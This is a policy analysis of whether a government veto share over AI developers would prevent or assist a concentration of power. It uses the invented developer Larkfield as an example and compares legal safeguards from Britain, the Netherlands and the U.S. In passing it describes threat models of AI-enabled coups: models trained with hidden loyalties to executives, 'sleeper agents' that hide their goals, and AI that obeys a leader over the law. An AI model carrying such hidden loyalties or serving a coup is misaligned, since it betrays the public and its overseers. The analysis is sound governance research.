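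None of the accord's reported terms requires a company to get the government's consent before it trains or releases a model. On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026). The appointment alone does not give Clayton a veto, but he could ask a company to delay a release, as the White House did with GPT-5.6, and a company that had just signed the accord might find it awkward to refuse.

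### Security or political leverage?

The supply-chain dispute has the best evidence of political leverage, because a judge in one of the two cases examined the government's motives and found retaliation. The order of events also suggests that Trump and Hegseth decided first and made the legal findings afterwards. The department did have a practical concern, since a commander needs to know whether a system will refuse a task during an operation. The D.C. Circuit's majority thought the department had "ample support" for its view of the risk. But that concern is a better reason for the department to end its own use of Claude than to punish the company for its public statements.

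The "woke AI" order is openly political, but it is public and applies to every supplier. A developer can find out what the government wants before bidding for a contract, whereas Anthropic could not find out until Lutnick's letter arrived. A published rule can still be bad, and officials could apply "neutrality" more strictly to companies they dislike.

The export controls are harder to judge. The government had received a specific warning, and it lifted the controls within three weeks of imposing them. In the same month it sought limits on GPT-5.6, which suggests officials were worried about what the new models could do and were not simply continuing their quarrel with Anthropic. Yet Anthropic faced criminal penalties, while OpenAI received a request. That may be because Fable 5 was already in public use and GPT-5.6 was not, or because the administration was on better terms with OpenAI.

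Amazon sells AI models of its own, so its part in this raises the possibility of private capture. But it probably did not raise the alarm to hurt a rival, because it is also a large investor in Anthropic and stood to lose from the shutdown.

The GPT-5.6 case is the closest of the four to an ordinary security review, because OpenAI showed the government what the model could do before releasing it. But the government had not published criteria for when OpenAI could go ahead. If the Commerce Department published the evidence behind Lutnick's letter, with the dangerous details removed, researchers could check whether the same jailbreak worked on rival models that the department took no action against.

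## Would a state veto over AI developers prevent or assist a concentration of power?

The U.S. government has barred Anthropic's products from defence work and kept foreigners from using two of its models, but it has no obvious power to stop a chief executive from quietly taking personal control of a company's best model. A golden share could give the government that power, but it could also give a president new leverage over the companies that build the most powerful AI. The danger in both cases is a concentration of power, in which one person or a small group gains control that courts, legislatures, voters and rivals can no longer check.

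### The case for a veto

The argument for a veto starts from the claim that a developer's leaders could gain power nobody else can match. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a study from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, makes this claim. Even a dictator today needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them may refuse an order. Sufficiently advanced AI could do their jobs without refusing. The study estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of such an AI, if each copy were as efficient as a human brain. The company's leaders would have those copies before anyone else.

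This forecast assumes AI that beats the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, which the paper described in April 2025 as far beyond the systems of the time. The claim is also weaker while several developers have similar models, because each could notice and resist what another was doing. But according to the paper, the risk would be serious even then, and rising costs are likely to reduce the number of competitors.

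Supporters of a veto think that only the state has the authority to stop such a company. Davidson told the podcaster Filan in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that the chief executives of AI companies face few effective checks in practice. Shareholders can sue and employees can leak information, but lawsuits are slow and a leak stops nobody by itself. Even OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* says that "democratic governments—not private companies acting alone" must ultimately determine the rules. That is a good argument for public authority, but it does not show that one president or minister should hold the power, since legislatures and courts are public authorities too.

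A veto over a company's decisions is less limited in practice than on paper, because the company may offer other things in return for consent. On paper, the holder can block but not command, which makes the veto look safe. A president with a veto over transfers of a model, for example, could keep it inside the company but could not order the company to train a new one. Fortune (2025) noted that the share in U.S. Steel falls short of the "total control" Trump had claimed, though it can outweigh all the other shareholders in certain circumstances.

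The last premise is that the holder of the veto, unlike a chief executive, answers to voters. The tax scholar Avi-Yonah, in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, expects voters to blame the government if an AI company it partly owns does serious harm. He thinks this might deter politicians from taking a stake, but it would also give them a reason to use a veto once they had one.

However, voters can judge only what they see, and they would notice a disaster but not a private agreement about who may use a model. If many of them get their news and advice from that model, a president who can influence its answers can also influence the people who are supposed to hold him to account.

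### The case against it

A state veto could also assist a concentration of power, depending on who holds it. Forethought lists heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the people most likely to stage a coup with AI. History gives more reason to fear heads of state than companies. Davidson said that corporate coups were rare and usually happened in very poor countries, and his main example was the American fruit company behind the phrase "banana republic". Examples of elected leaders who removed the checks on their own power are easier to find. He thought the best was Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020.

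A president also has less to hide than a company executive. If an executive secretly trained a model to obey him, someone might discover it five years later with a new test, whereas a president can openly claim that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief. But Davidson pointed out that AI companies have exclusive access to their own models by default, a large advantage that a head of state could get only by intervening substantially. A golden share would give a head of state a way to intervene, which is probably the best reason to be wary of one.

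Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent, though he called the number "very made up". He did not say how much of that risk came from companies and how much from presidents, so the estimate does not show which is the greater danger.

A government that can block a company's decisions can also use that power to make the company comply with other demands. Calder might offer a training centre in return for consent, but an AI developer could offer access to its models or influence over their answers, which may be worth more to a politician and would be harder to trace.

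A veto held by one person also creates a single point of failure. Forethought makes this argument about a single national AI project. If the government and the armed forces depended on one supplier, a flaw in its models would affect all their systems. Similar problems could arise if one person held a veto over several suppliers. Davidson suggests that the armed forces could put two companies' AI in the same robot, so that one system controls it and the other can shut it down. This works only if the companies are independent. A president with a veto over both could put the same pressure on them, and neither system would then be a reliable check on the other.

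Finally, the trade could stay secret. Companies are least likely to release the models that are best at hacking or designing weapons, so few outsiders would know what those models could do, let alone who was using them. U.S. Steel had to tell its workers about its plan for Granite City, but an AI company would have no such reason to tell anyone that the president had received a private copy of its model.

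### Three risk factors

Forethought identifies three things that would make a coup easier: AI that openly obeys particular people, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful AI. A veto would affect each differently.

AI that is openly loyal to a head of state might come about if a government rushed to replace soldiers with robots during an international crisis. The developers could train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. The robots might then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers might have refused.

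A state veto would do little to stop a head of state from using obedient robots to concentrate power, because the veto would belong to the government buying them. It might even make that outcome more likely. Forethought wants developers to forbid this use in their contracts, partly because a government cannot change a supplier's terms by itself. Anthropic did something similar when it refused to allow Claude in fully autonomous weapons. A president who could veto a developer's financing would have another way to make it drop such terms.

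A state veto could help stop a chief executive from replacing the company's engineers with AI that obeys only him, but only if the charter listed that decision as one the state can veto. Golden shares seldom cover how a company runs its research.

An AI with a hidden loyalty appears to serve its users or the public but secretly works for someone else. Forethought thinks executives at AI companies are the most likely to create one. An executive could tell the company's AI systems to build the loyalty into the next model, which would pass it on to its successors until one of them controlled military equipment. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them.

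A veto probably makes little difference to the risk of hidden loyalties in AI models. It does not reveal whether a model has one. Its holder could refuse to let a company supply the army until independent auditors had examined the model, its training data and its code, but the protection would come from the audit, which a law could require without any veto. An official might also demand a hidden loyalty to himself as a condition of consent, though Davidson thinks a president would probably not need the loyalty to be hidden.

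A state veto could make much more difference to exclusive access, but whether it limits or increases that access depends on which decisions need consent. A veto over moving a model out of the company could stop one person from taking it, while a veto over releasing the model could keep it in the hands of a few people. If a president blocks a release because the model is too good at hacking, but the company's leaders go on using it, the public is safer from hackers and those leaders gain a larger advantage over everyone else. Their advantage will keep growing if they use the model to build a better one.

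Forethought recommends sharing dangerous capabilities with several trusted bodies, such as auditors, AI safety institutes and both the executive and the legislature, because the risk of a coup is highest when only one actor has access. A veto alone does not spread access in this way. If a president gets access in return for his consent, two parties have the model instead of one, but they may work together rather than check each other.

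### One share, two outcomes

An invented developer called Larkfield shows how the same share could work in both directions. Larkfield has issued a golden share modelled on the one in U.S. Steel. It needs written consent from the president or his designee for the following decisions:

- moving control of its most capable model, or of the computers that run it, outside the company
- raising more than $5 billion in new shares or loans
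- changing its charter

As at U.S. Steel, anything it does without consent is void, and the charter sets no criteria or deadline for the president's decision.

In the first scenario, Larkfield trains a model far better than its rivals' at hacking and AI research. The chief executive, who controls most of the votes on the board, proposes to give a private company she owns an exclusive license to the model, along with a third of Larkfield's computers. She says the deal is for security. Without the golden share, the board could approve it in a week. Other shareholders might sue, but the case could take months, and the judge would probably ask whether she had paid a fair price, not whether she had become too powerful.

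With the golden share, she has to ask the president, and he refuses. If she goes ahead anyway, a court can declare the licence void and order her to return the computers. This is a real check that the government might otherwise lack. The law on foreign acquisitions does not apply because everyone involved is American, and export controls mainly restrict foreigners' access. Competition law might apply, but it is designed to protect markets, not to stop someone from gaining political power.

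The chief executive could still get around the veto in several ways. A model is a set of computer files, so she could copy it before anyone cancels the licence. She could also leave the model where it is and stop her colleagues from using it, which does not require consent. Or she could offer the president private access in return for his signature, and the veto would protect the public only if he did not want it. If he accepted, the two of them would share a model that nobody else could use, and the only public record would be an ordinary approval.

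In the second scenario, the chief executive has done nothing wrong, but Larkfield is running out of money. It has $9 billion in cash and spends $3 billion a month more than it earns. Investors are ready to put in $20 billion, and the company asks the president for consent. He does not reply. After a month, an official calls to say that the White House would like its own version of the model, without safeguards and unavailable to Congress and other agencies. The official adds that the model's answers about the president's record seem unfair.

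Larkfield has two months of cash left, while the president loses nothing by waiting. The board agrees to both requests, so he doesn't have to use the veto. He signs a document that approves the sale of shares and mentions nothing else.

This hold over a developer's financing could be powerful because building frontier AI is expensive. Hindustan Times' *The Socialist Temptation of Sam Altman*, an editorial against a government stake in OpenAI, reports that the company plans to spend $600 billion on infrastructure by 2030. It predicts that even a stock market listing would raise nowhere near enough.

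Outsiders would be more likely to notice the changed answers than the private access. Researchers could ask the model the same questions before and after the change, though Larkfield might call the difference a routine update. Employees might also talk to journalists, but there will be fewer employees to do so if AI takes over most of their work.

A court might well find that the president had unconstitutionally interfered with Larkfield's speech, as a California judge found in Anthropic's case. But someone would have to sue, and Larkfield had little reason to because it got its money. If it had started with $60 billion, it could have waited 20 months, long enough to publish the demand, look for other ways to cut its spending, or go to court.

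### Public control, no control or separate tools

People who want public control of AI companies mostly worry about the chief executive in the first scenario. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* quotes Senator Sanders, who argued that public shares and board seats would let the government "block decisions that hurt our citizens". His bill relies on ordinary shares, while Avi-Yonah calls for a golden share. Avi-Yonah sees regulation as the main benefit of public ownership, so he criticises a proposal by professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz to give the public shares in AI companies but only limited rights to influence them.

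Avi-Yonah compares his plan to the golden shares in privatised British utilities and to the American regulation of railways and power companies in the early twentieth century. The American comparison supports a regulator at least as well as a veto share, because officials controlled prices and supervised companies continuously. He also does not say who would hold the share, and at Larkfield the choice of holder determined the outcome.

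Opponents worry more about the president in the second scenario. The R Street Institute argues that political interference is more dangerous in AI than in steel or cars, because people use AI's answers to form beliefs and make decisions. It asks whether a company would change its model's outputs, content policies and release decisions to suit the executive. Its *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats equity stakes and profit-sharing as "soft" nationalisation, and prefers broad taxes or general regulation.

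David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, similarly warned that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that is already under way (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). He said a central government AI could "curate reality" and make people's benefits depend on approved behaviour. Sacks was criticising Sanders's plan for 50 percent government ownership, but a president could seek the same influence over an AI's answers through a veto.

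A private owner could also use an AI model to shape what people believe. Davidson said that Elon Musk was already altering the prompts of Grok, xAI's model, to promote political views he liked. Competition offers some protection, since users who dislike Grok's answers can switch to another model. It would offer much less if one developer pulled far ahead, which is the situation supporters of a veto have in mind.

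Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, share the senator's aims but would use different tools for revenue and control. They argue that a government that owned half of an AI company would profit from its growth, and so have a reason to weaken regulation and suppress competition. They say Norway's oil investments have made its government slower to act on climate change. They would raise money through taxes instead, such as one on data centres' energy use. For control, they would combine regulation with a "public option", an AI model built and run by public institutions, such as Switzerland's Apertus.

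Their main objection does not apply to a pure golden share, because its holder gets no profits. A public model could reduce a company's exclusive access, but only if it were nearly as good as the company's own. They accept that Apertus does not seriously compete with the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If a public model did catch up, who in the government controlled it would matter as much as who held a veto.

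In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) would allow a small public stake but not a veto. He wants a separate fund to hold the stake, with few or no votes and no power over a model's outputs. He also warns that companies may offer shares in exchange for "political indulgence", because a government may investigate a company less aggressively if it owns part of it.

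Although Forethought describes the danger from heads of state in detail, it recommends contracts that let both companies and governments veto particularly dangerous projects. A golden share gives that power only to the government. Davidson prefers several regulated developers to one central project, though he thinks that several companies could be in a weak position to refuse a president who wanted models without guardrails. This is presumably because the president could buy from a rival instead.

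### Do existing powers make a share redundant?

A sceptic could argue against both sides that a golden share would change little, because governments already have stronger powers. Kalash counts export controls, dependence on government contracts and national security vetoes as forms of nationalisation that have already begun. Officials have used some of these against Anthropic and may have others.

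In 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which also contains the law on foreign acquisitions, to make developers of powerful AI models share their safety test results with the government, according to the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the act also lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept defence contracts. She writes that a president might be able to use it to claim so much computing power that nobody outside a government project could train a frontier model, but that this use is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

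The sceptic is right that a president does not need a golden share to frighten a developer, so refusing to create one would not remove the danger in the second scenario. But a golden share could allow a veto of decisions that the other powers may not cover, such as an American company's sale of shares to American investors or a deal its chief executive makes with her own private company.

The golden share would also free the president from some of the law that restrains him now. Lutnick and Hegseth had to rely on statutes when they acted against Anthropic, which gave the courts something to examine. Under Larkfield's charter, a president could refuse by not signing a letter, and the company would have agreed to this in advance. The golden share might add only a little to his power, but the added power would be the hardest to challenge.

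### When each effect prevails

The share has the same terms in both scenarios, but the scenarios differ in what the president wants and how badly the company needs his consent. The table lists these and other conditions that affect the outcome.

| Condition | Veto more likely to prevent a concentration of power | Veto more likely to assist one |
|---|---|---|
| The holder's aims | Wants no private access to the model and no say over its answers | Wants either of these |
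| Decisions that need consent | Moving control of the model out of the company | Raising money or releasing a model |
| The company's finances | It can wait a year or more | It needs money within months |
| Other developers | Several strong rivals outside the holder's control | No strong rival, or one holder with a veto over all of them |
| Who can see the dealings | Legislators, auditors and employees | Only the holder and the company's leaders |

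The holder's aims matter most, but they are the hardest to know in advance and can change with an election. The list of decisions that need the holder's consent is easier to control. If Larkfield had needed consent only to move its model out of the company, the president could still have stopped the chief executive's deal but could not have held up the financing. The president might still have traded his consent for private access, so a short list reduces the danger of collusion without removing it.

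A golden share as broad as the one in U.S. Steel would probably do more to assist a concentration of power than to prevent one, at least in a company that regularly needs new money. It would give a president many chances to bargain, while a chief executive could still restrict access to a model without asking anyone. Even a badly designed veto might be worth having if one developer were far ahead of the rest and its leaders were already resisting the courts, but by then the company might be able to ignore it.

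## Which procedures could keep a veto over AI developers from being abused?

In the Larkfield example, a president got a private AI model and kinder answers about his record by leaving a letter unanswered. The company's charter made this easy because it set no deadline, listed no grounds for refusal and let him ask for anything in return. The table lists nine safeguards that would have made it harder. All nine have precedents in existing law or practice, but all have weaknesses.

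| Safeguard | Abuse it blocks | Working model | How an officeholder can evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A holder with fixed tenure, or several who must agree | Dismissing an official who will not misuse the veto | Governors of the U.S. Federal Reserve | Appoint loyal people as terms end |
| A closed list of grounds | Refusing in order to win votes or help a donor | Britain's investment law, which allows only national security grounds | Stretch a broad ground |
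| A deadline, after which silence is consent | Using delay as pressure | EU merger control | Stop the clock with questions |
| Written reasons | Refusing for a reason nobody would defend in public | Britain's published notices of its orders | Repeat the words of the statute |
| A public register of contacts | Applying pressure by telephone | U.S. rules for formal agency hearings | Use a go-between, or write nothing down |
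| A court that can see classified evidence | Inventing a secret danger | Closed hearings in Britain | Make a deal, so that nobody sues |
| Notice to the legislature | Hiding a decision from political opponents | Britain's annual report to Parliament | Report late, or only in totals |
| A bar on unrelated conditions | Trading consent for favours | The U.S. law on foreign acquisitions | Call the favour voluntary |
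| Expiry unless renewed | Keeping a veto after its purpose has gone | The one-year Dutch order at Nexperia | Renew it as a matter of routine |

### Britain's investment law and the LetterOne case

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets one minister block or undo the purchase of a company. The business secretary first held this power, and the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a Cabinet Office minister, holds it now. The minister has 30 working days to decide whether to examine a deal in depth, then 30 more to examine it, and can extend the examination by another 45.

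To make a final order, the minister must conclude that the deal creates a risk to national security, and must reasonably consider the order necessary and proportionate. The Act does not define national security. The minister must publish a notice of each final order and report to Parliament every year, though the report is mostly totals.

LetterOne, a Luxembourg investment group, brought the first challenge to reach judgment. In January 2021, about a year before the Act came into force, it had bought Upp, a small company building a fibre broadband network in East Anglia. LetterOne's ultimate owners include Mikhail Fridman, Petr Aven and German Khan, whom Britain sanctioned in 2022, according to Global Sanctions' *UK Court of Appeal rejects Letter One’s appeal on compensation* (2025). On 19 December 2022 the government ordered LetterOne to sell all of Upp because of the risk from LetterOne's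 Russian owners. LetterOne sold the network at a loss to a rival, nexfibre, according to ISPreview's *Court Rejects L1 Compensation Appeal Over Forced Sale of UK Broadband Network* (2025).

LetterOne argued that the order was disproportionate, that the procedure was unfair, that the minister had considered irrelevant matters, and that the lack of compensation violated its right to property. The High Court rejected all four arguments in November 2024. 3VB's *Rory Phillips KC and Emmanuel Sheppard successful in first decision* explains that LetterOne got permission to appeal only on compensation. The Court of Appeal dismissed that appeal in *L1T FM Holdings Limited -v- Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025). CMS's *UK Court of Appeal rules no right to full compensation* says the ruling confirms that the government has wide discretion and that investors bear the risk of large losses.

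The British court did more than an American one could have, because it examined whether the order was proportionate. Clifford Chance's *UK High Court Upholds Government Order to Divest* (2024) nevertheless presents the High Court judgment as a reminder of how much judges defer to the government on national security. The owners' links to Russia gave the government an obvious security argument, so the case doesn't show how judges would treat a minister who invented a danger. Review can also be slow. LetterOne waited 23 months for its first judgment and almost three years for the appeal.

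### A minister and a court at Nexperia

Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, supplies the car and consumer electronics industries and belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese company. On 30 September 2025 Vincent Karremans, the economic affairs minister in a caretaker government, used the Goods Availability Act of 1952 to take temporary control over Nexperia's major decisions. No minister had used the Act before, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). For one year, Nexperia needed the government's approval to move parts of its business, dismiss executives or make other significant strategic decisions (Saha, *Dutch government lifts controls on Nexperia*, 2025).

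The Dutch order on Nexperia worked like a temporary golden share. The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) says the minister could block or reverse decisions that might harm the company, its future as a Dutch and European business, or Europe's supply of chips. A minister could justify many refusals on those grounds. The ministry announced the order only on 12 October, and two days later Dutch News' *Minister to brief parliament on “historic” takeover at Nexperia* (2025) reported that Karremans, the minister, would brief parliament. Baker McKenzie's *Dutch Government Uses Rare Emergency Powers to Intervene in Chinese-Owned Nexperia* (2025) explains that Nexperia could challenge the order in court but would have to obey it in the meantime.

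Meanwhile, some of Nexperia's directors had gone to the Enterprise Chamber, the Amsterdam appeal court's division for company disputes. In early October the court suspended the chief executive and put all but one of Nexperia's shares under a temporary administrator. Wingtech's holding company still owns the shares but has lost its majority of the votes. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) says the government played no part in this, and the court's explanation, Rechtspraak's *Ruling Nexperia Enterprise Chamber*, says the ruling does not concern the minister's order.

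China then restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites, which disrupted chip supplies. On 19 November the Dutch government suspended the minister's order after talks with Chinese officials. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, Nexperia still has to tell the minister when it transfers production resources or knowledge between its facilities.

The court's measures outlasted the minister's. The Enterprise Chamber held a public hearing on 14 January 2026. On 11 February it found valid grounds to doubt that Nexperia had been properly managed, ordered an investigation and kept the chief executive suspended, according to Dutch News' *Court orders investigation into chipmaker Nexperia* (2026) and Evertiq's *Dutch court orders investigation into Nexperia governance* (2026).

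Karremans may have been right to suspend his order, since European carmakers needed the chips. But he could do so as part of a negotiation with China. He could not offer China the chief executive's return, because that decision belonged to a court, the Enterprise Chamber, which made it harder to trade. The Enterprise Chamber is only a partial model for AI, though, because it examines whether people are running a company properly, not whether they are becoming too powerful.

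### Can the holder of a U.S. veto be independent?

Fixed tenure protects an official who refuses to misuse a veto, but the U.S. Congress can seldom provide it after the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. By statute, he could dismiss her only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The court ruled six to three that the statute was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected FTC commissioners.

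The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it under him. In its view, executive power includes making binding rules, deciding cases inside an agency and suing companies. Using a statute to forbid a private company to raise money would almost certainly count too. A golden share is a little less clear, because the veto comes from the company's charter and the government could claim to be acting as a shareholder. But an official who uses that share to carry out public policy would probably have to be removable as well.

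The ruling also weakens Senator Sanders's bill for a public fund that would own half of each large AI company. His bill protected the fund's commissioners from dismissal in nearly the same words that the court struck down about two weeks later. A court might see the commission as an investment manager, but its job would include promoting public safety through its votes.

The same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the court left Lisa Cook in office as a governor of the Federal Reserve, the U.S. central bank, while her lawsuit continues. Trump had tried to dismiss her over alleged false statements on mortgage documents. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". The court held that Trump first had to explain the evidence to Cook and tell her how and by when she could respond. It also said the cause must be substantial, so that a president cannot use a minor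 misstep as a pretext for appointing someone more agreeable.

The court justified this exception by the American tradition of keeping monetary policy out of politics, which goes back to the First Bank of the United States in 1791. An agency overseeing AI developers would have no such history. Congress could give the veto to the Federal Reserve, but courts might decide that the exception does not cover work so far from monetary policy.

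Congress can still require several people to agree before a commission acts. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests minimum attendance rules and supermajority votes, which could force a commission's majority to win over a member from the other party. It warns that such rules may slow an agency down or stop it from acting.

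That drawback can be useful if a refusal requires the vote. Suppose a commission has five members, no more than three from one party, and needs four votes to refuse consent. If the president dismisses the two members from the other party, the remaining three cannot refuse anything, so he loses the veto. If the company instead needs four votes for approval, the same dismissals would block every request and give him more leverage. He could still nominate weak members for the other party's seats, but the Senate would have to confirm them.

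The decision could also be given to federal judges, whom a president cannot dismiss. The government already needs a judge's order to block a merger under competition law. A similar rule could require it to ask a court to stop an AI developer from moving its best model, instead of refusing consent itself.

### Making the other safeguards harder to evade

The grounds for a veto have to be narrow to be useful. National security is too broad, because almost anything an AI developer does could affect it. The ground that helped Belgium's golden shares pass the European court's test was limited to energy. For Larkfield's financing, the only ground could be that an investor would gain control of the company's most capable model or access to its files. A president who wanted to block the financing out of dislike for the model's answers would then have to claim falsely that the investors were dangerous.

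The law on foreign acquisitions already ties the terms CFIUS may set to a risk "that arises as a result of the covered transaction", as Lawfare quotes it. Yet U.S. Steel's charter includes a veto over pay cuts, which has little to do with foreign ownership. A stronger rule would cancel any agreement that officials and a developer make while a request is pending, unless they publish it with the decision. Officials could still describe a favour as voluntary, but they would have to do so publicly.

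Approvals need written reasons as much as refusals do, because the abuse at Larkfield ended with an approval. The reasons should also describe the evidence and the specific danger, which Biden's order against Nippon Steel did not do.

Under EU merger law, a deal counts as approved if the European Commission misses its deadline. The Commission can pause the deadline while it waits for information, and CFIUS reviews often restart when companies withdraw and refile. A cap on the total length of all pauses would prevent most of these delays. The cap also has to be short enough for companies that need money quickly, since a 120-day review would have bankrupted Larkfield.

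The rules for formal hearings at U.S. agencies come closest to a register of contacts. If an outsider privately contacts an official about the merits of a case, the official must put the message on the public record, with a memo on anything said by telephone. In 1993 a federal appeals court held that this rule applies to contacts from the president and White House staff, although *Slaughter* may have weakened that ruling by treating agency officials as the president's subordinates. An official could evade the rule by writing no memo. Requiring both the official and the company to record each call would make evasion riskier, because either one's record could reveal the other's omission.

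British judges can examine secret evidence in a closed hearing. The company cannot attend, but a lawyer with security clearance argues on its behalf and usually cannot discuss the evidence with it afterwards. This is a poor substitute for answering the evidence directly, but it gives the company more than *Ralls*, which entitles American companies only to the unclassified evidence.

Courts can stop an abusive veto only if someone sues, and Lawfare points out that companies rarely go to court over terms they have formally accepted. A statute could give investors who lost a deal the right to challenge a decision, though the Constitution limits who can sue in federal court.

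Expiry dates have worked in the United States when Congress wrote them into law. Lawfare notes that the rescue programme of the 2008 financial crisis had one, and that the government later sold its stakes in the companies it rescued. But renewal can become a habit, as with the national emergency over Iran, which presidents have renewed every year since 1979. If the president alone decides whether to renew a golden share, the company also has a reason to please him as the expiry date approaches, so the legislature should have to vote on each renewal.

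### What Congress has proposed

Members of Congress introduced several bills on government stakes in 2026, but they mostly cover how the government buys and sells shares, not how it uses a veto. In February the Republican and Democratic leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee pressed the administration to finish a legal opinion on its stakes in mining companies (Northey and Cama, *Congress weighs legislation to cover Trump mineral deals*, 2026).

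| Bill | What it would do | Bearing on a veto |
|---|---|---|
| INVEST Act (Senator Husted, Republican) | Make agencies sell their stakes within eight years | Names golden shares explicitly |
| Senate defence bill, section 1051 | Let a Pentagon office buy shares in mineral, chemical and battery companies | Bars the office from taking board seats or other voting representation |
| DPA Modernization Act (Representative Davidson, Republican) | Let agencies buy shares when a company cannot raise private money on reasonable terms | Keeps total government ownership below 15 percent |
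| American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (Senator Sanders, independent) | Take half the shares of large AI companies | Gives a public commission votes and board seats |

The U.S. Senate's *INVEST Act* (2026) is the only one of the four that would clearly end golden shares. Senator Jon Husted warned in a statement from his office that future administrations could use government stakes to "influence private companies and advance political agendas". The bill went to the Senate's homeland security committee on 16 June, according to FastDemocracy's *S 4798* (2026).

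The bill would be a weak safeguard as written. Eight years is two presidential terms, and the bill has no rules for using a veto in the meantime. It also tells agencies to "liquidate" golden shares without explaining how to sell a share whose value lies almost entirely in its veto. A private buyer would presumably want that veto, so canceling the share would be safer. The bill covers investments that a federal agency holds, but Trump wrote that he himself holds the golden share in U.S. Steel, so his lawyers could argue that the share falls outside the bill.

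The Senate defence bill offers a better model for notifying the legislature. *Senate NDAA Would Give the Pentagon an Equity Portfolio* (DeHaven, 2026) reports that the Pentagon office would have to brief the defence committees after agreeing on terms, then wait 15 business days before investing, or 30 if the investment is worth $50 million or more. Congress could object during that time, before the deal became final. DeHaven, who works for the libertarian Cato Institute and opposes government equity stakes, says the bill requires checks for foreign influence but does not appear to stop officials' relatives or political allies from profiting.

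Davidson's bill would also require the government to sell its shares once this is commercially feasible. The bill would renew the Defense Production Act. Reason's *Trump Keeps Taking Equity Shares of Private Companies* (2026) criticises the bill for writing Trump's practice into law.

Sanders's bill would remove an existing check on the government's directors, since shareholders could not sue them for pursuing the government's public aims, as American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, which opposes the bill, notes. A shareholder might have no case if those directors pressed a company to change its model's answers in the name of public safety. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

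### Larkfield with all nine safeguards

Suppose Larkfield's charter now includes every safeguard. A five-member commission holds the veto and needs four votes to refuse. It has 30 days to decide and can pause that deadline for at most 15 days. It may refuse only if an investor would gain control of the model or access to its files. Larkfield again has $9 billion, spends $3 billion a month more than it earns, and asks for consent to raise $20 billion.

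The commission can no longer block the money by staying silent. Without a decision, Larkfield can take it after 30 days with $6 billion left, or after 45 days with $4.5 billion left.

A White House official then calls to ask for the private model and kinder answers. Both the official and the company must record the call, and neither request has anything to do with the investors. Larkfield can refuse because it knows it will probably get its money within weeks. This is the biggest change from the original example, in which the board gave in because it was running out of time.

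To get an actual refusal, the president could tell the commission that secret intelligence shows one investor is working for a foreign government. He can dismiss members who doubt it, but he needs four votes, and each dismissal leaves fewer members to vote. If he persuades four members, Larkfield can sue, and a judge can look at the intelligence.

If Larkfield sued over a refusal and waited as long as LetterOne did for a first judgment, it would need $69 billion to survive until the ruling. The right to sue would do little to help the company unless a refusal expired without a judge's confirmation within, say, two weeks.

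The attempt is more likely to succeed if it starts earlier. Larkfield's chief executive has dinner with a presidential adviser a month before the company asks for consent. Neither has to record the conversation, because no request is pending. She mentions that the company will need money, and he brings up the model's answers. Larkfield changes those answers in its next update. The commission then approves the financing in ten days, for good reasons, and notifies Congress.

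All nine safeguards would have worked as designed, and the president would still have got what he wanted. A register of every contact between senior officials and the company would make this harder, but two people who both benefit can agree to leave a contact out. Researchers who regularly tested the model might notice the new answers, and an employee might explain them to a journalist.

These safeguards cover only the veto, so the president could still threaten Larkfield with export controls or the loss of government contracts. The simplest protection against abuse of the veto over financing is to leave financing off the list of decisions that need consent.

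### What the safeguards would cost

A copied model is hard to get back, so someone has to be able to stop a transfer at once. If Larkfield's chief executive planned to move the model to her own company tonight, a commission that needed four votes and a judge's approval would act too late. The British minister can make an interim order while reviewing a deal. A similar order for AI could last a few days and end unless a court extended it.

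If silence counts as consent, an understaffed office could let a harmful transfer through by missing a deadline. The rule suits financing, where delay can ruin the company and the government can usually deal with a bad investor later. But if the government misses the deadline on a request to move the model, the model should stay where it is, and the company should be able to ask a court for a quick decision.

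Publishing reasons can also reveal secrets. A full description of the weakness the Commerce Department feared in Anthropic's models might have helped attackers exploit it. A register of contacts could show that a company is short of money and frighten its lenders. The government could publish a summary at once and the rest after a delay, and give the full record immediately to a court and a congressional committee. But a president's allies might control the committee, and the officials who want to hide something would often be the ones deciding what counts as secret.

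An independent holder creates a different problem, because voters cannot remove it. In *Slaughter*, the majority argued that people should know whom to blame and fire when an official uses power badly. It added that agencies free of the president often become more dependent on Congress rather than free of politics. If AI companies captured an independent commission, a president who noticed could do little about it.

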